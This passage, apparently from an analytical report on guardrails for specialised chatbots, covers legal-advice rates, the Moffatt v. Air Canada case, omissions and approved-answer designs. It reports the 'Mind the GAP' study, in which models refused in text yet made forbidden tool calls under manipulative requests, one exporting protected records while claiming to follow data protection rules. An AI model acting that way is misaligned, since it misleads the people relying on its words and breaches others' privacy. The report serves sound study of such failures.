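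Across 23 models, 58.4 per cent of the 26,910 responses gave legal advice. The rates ranged from 20.3 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5 per cent for DeepSeek R1. These were general chatbots with no operator ban on legal advice, so the figures show the default behaviour that an operator who wanted such a ban would have to change.

The boundary was hard to draw even for people with legal training. Two of the researchers independently labelled 102 responses, using a guide written for each case. Their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model that labelled the full set agreed with each of them at only about 0.6. A guard that enforced this rule would have to classify the same borderline cases.

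### Who is speaking, and to whom

A wealth manager might routinely advise a client to "start with a diversified portfolio of index funds", but a software supplier whose chatbot gives the same advice may have unintentionally started acting as a financial adviser. The listener also matters, because American brokers owe a stricter duty to members of the public than to institutions, as Gehrmann and colleagues explain.

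The meaning of a sentence can depend on the question it answers. "That firm is great at that" sounds harmless on its own, but not as an answer to a question about which accountants can help a company avoid audits.

The rules also vary by place and over time. Escher and colleagues describe a 1999 case in which a federal court found that a program for writing wills and similar documents was practising law. The Texas legislature then changed its statute to exempt software that carries a disclaimer. This made the same program with the same output lawful in Texas, but the amendment did not bind other states.

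When users said which state they lived in, 21 of the 23 chatbots gave reserved legal advice more often, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points. This detail probably made a specific answer easier to write.

This dependence on context is a good explanation of why an off-the-shelf guard fails, because its developers cannot know who will use it. The bank has less difficulty because it knows its own licence and country, can look up whether a customer is a private individual or a company, and can put these facts in the guard's policy. The guard still has to read the whole conversation, since no account record shows what "that" refers to.

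### Expert knowledge and human judgement

A lack of expertise may explain why none of Bloomberg's guards caught a question about which documents would show how to keep "ESG non-compliance" out of a quarterly disclosure. Recognising the problem requires knowing that ESG stands for environmental, social and governance standards, and that hiding a breach from investors may be misconduct. But a lack of expertise can't explain why the guards missed "Should I buy SPY today?", because it takes no expertise to see that the question asks for advice.

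Rules written for people create a different problem. A compliance officer who reads "never recommend an investment" understands its purpose and will apply it to a hint or a flattering comparison. Software may look only for the word "recommend". *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that rewrites each rule to capture the effect the organisation wants to prevent, then breaks it into questions with definite answers. For the bank, these might be:

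- Does the text present an investment as good, bad or better than another?
- Does it connect an investment to this customer's needs?

A formula then combines the answers, for example by reporting a violation if either answer is yes. The system tests the formula on a sample passage. If the formula misses the violation, a language model looks for the fault and repairs it. This makes a decision easier to trace, but somebody still has to judge whether "popular with careful savers" presents a fund as good.

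Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that rules are harder to enforce in domains that rely on judgement. Across their ten models, attacks succeeded an average of 34 per cent of the time in insurance and 17 per cent in credit. They suggest this is because lending decisions follow explicit thresholds, whereas insurance staff interpret policies and make exceptions. The explanation is plausible, but they list an insurance-claims review and an investment adviser under credit, so the comparison is weak evidence for it.

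### Few examples and changing rules

Specialised examples are hard to collect and label. Bloomberg's four events produced an average of 84 rule-breaking answers per category. The discrimination category had just ten user messages, partly because participants were reluctant to write them. AEGIS caught five of the ten, so its true recall could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. In the legal study, labelling every response by hand would have taken almost 31 weeks of full-time work.

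It is less clear how much a larger supply of labelled examples would help. Gehrmann and colleagues tested existing guards but did not train one on their own labels. Poly-Guard shows that machines can write examples in bulk, but a guard trained on them might learn to spot blatant fraud and still miss a customer's casual request for a tip.

Specialised operators also have to keep up with changes made by their regulators and model providers. Under Anthropic's published principles in 2023, Claude was supposed to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. The 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial adviser. Escher and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5, released after this change, gave reserved legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

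The two models also differ in size and ability, so the new principles may not account for the whole increase. Either way, a bank that relied on a model's default caution could lose that protection when it upgraded the model, even if the bank's own policy stayed the same.

### A wrong answer that no filter would flag

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to the airline's page on these fares, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline turned him down.

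A tribunal in British Columbia decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. It rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, but a modern assistant could easily make the same mistake.

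The answer was polite and on topic, and it would have been useful if true. A scope guard, a search for banned words and a filter for harmful content would all have passed it. To catch the error, a guard would have needed to compare the answer with the airline's current refund terms. For the bank, the equivalent control is a rule that any statement about fees, refunds or deadlines must match an approved page.

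### Errors of omission

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Gehrmann and colleagues note that American investment advisers may not omit facts from their marketing if doing so changes its meaning. "This fund returned 9 per cent last year" may be true, but it could mislead a customer if the fund lost 20 per cent the year before. A filter that looks for forbidden content would not flag the sentence.

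Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. The lawyers criticised the chatbots for failing to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases, the chatbots offered options without learning enough about the user's situation, and some of these could have drawn the attention of officials seeking to deport the user. At other times, the chatbots asked for sensitive information they did not need.

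The chatbots also suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation less often as the conversation went on. They did so in 81.0 per cent of all responses, but the rate fell by a median of 12.6 percentage points between the first and second replies, a drop that a one-message test could not have measured.

The bank can address some omissions with requirements that a program can check. For example, it could require any answer that gives a fund's return for one year to include its returns for the past five. Questions the assistant fails to ask are harder to handle, because whether it should ask about a customer's debts, health or immigration status depends on the case, and no fixed list will cover every case.

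### Refusing in words but not in actions

Some assistants can also use tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as look up an account. A guard that checks only the final answer does not cover these calls.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that refuse a request in text also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models simulated tools in six domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Most of the requests used manipulation to obtain forbidden data. In one case, a model queried and exported the protected records while replying that it had to follow data protection protocols.

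Instructions to check authorisation before using a tool helped considerably. For GPT-5.2, the share of attempts without a forbidden tool call rose from 31 to 73 per cent. But even with these instructions, models refused in text and made the forbidden call anyway in 219 cases, or about 5 per cent of attempts. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3 per cent of the cases where it refused in text.

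Law accounted for 108 of the 219 cases, although models made fewer forbidden calls there than in most other domains. Cartagena and Teixeira think that legal terms such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" lead a model to write a refusal but don't stop it from using the tool.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they look. A model can call a tool and refuse to share the data only after the output reveals that it is confidential. At a bank, however, opening another customer's record could be a breach even if the assistant never discloses the contents. The simulated tools also returned everything the model requested, whereas a real system should check permissions first.

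When the researchers added software that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before. But under the ordinary prompt, the share of attempts that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The bank should therefore put access rules in the account software and test the assistant's tool calls separately from its text.

### Why a narrow domain can be easier

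There is also a good case that specialisation makes control easier. A general chatbot has to deal with any subject, so nobody can list its acceptable answers, but a bank's customers ask many of the same questions about cards, fees and lost passwords. If 400 answers covered most of these, a compliance officer could check them all in about 33 hours at five minutes each, far less time than checking the training examples for fine-tuning would take.

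The assistant could then choose an approved answer instead of writing a new one. Constrained decoding can limit its output to a number from 1 to 400, and ordinary software can display the matching text. No customer could get such an assistant to write a fund tip, because it could output only a number. A chatbot that quoted Air Canada's page on reduced fares would also have given Moffatt the right rule.

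A narrow subject makes a domain easier to control only if the range of correct answers is also narrow. Programming in C3 AI's own language is a narrow subject, but it requires knowledge that general models lack, and nobody could list every correct program in advance. Even when a bank's model stays on topic, neither a scope instruction nor domain certification prevents it from giving a bad answer about the bank's own funds.

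Using only approved answers also makes the assistant less helpful. For example, none of the 400 approved answers may fit a customer whose card stops working abroad the day before a funeral. The bank could let the model write freely about everyday services and use only approved text for investments, refunds and complaints, where a wrong sentence would do the most harm.

An assistant can break a rule through its choice of text, even if every word has been approved. Suppose a customer asks "Which fund should I buy?" and the assistant displays the approved factsheet for Fund A. The customer will probably read this choice as a recommendation. For that question, the software should show every fund in alphabetical order or pass the customer to a qualified adviser.
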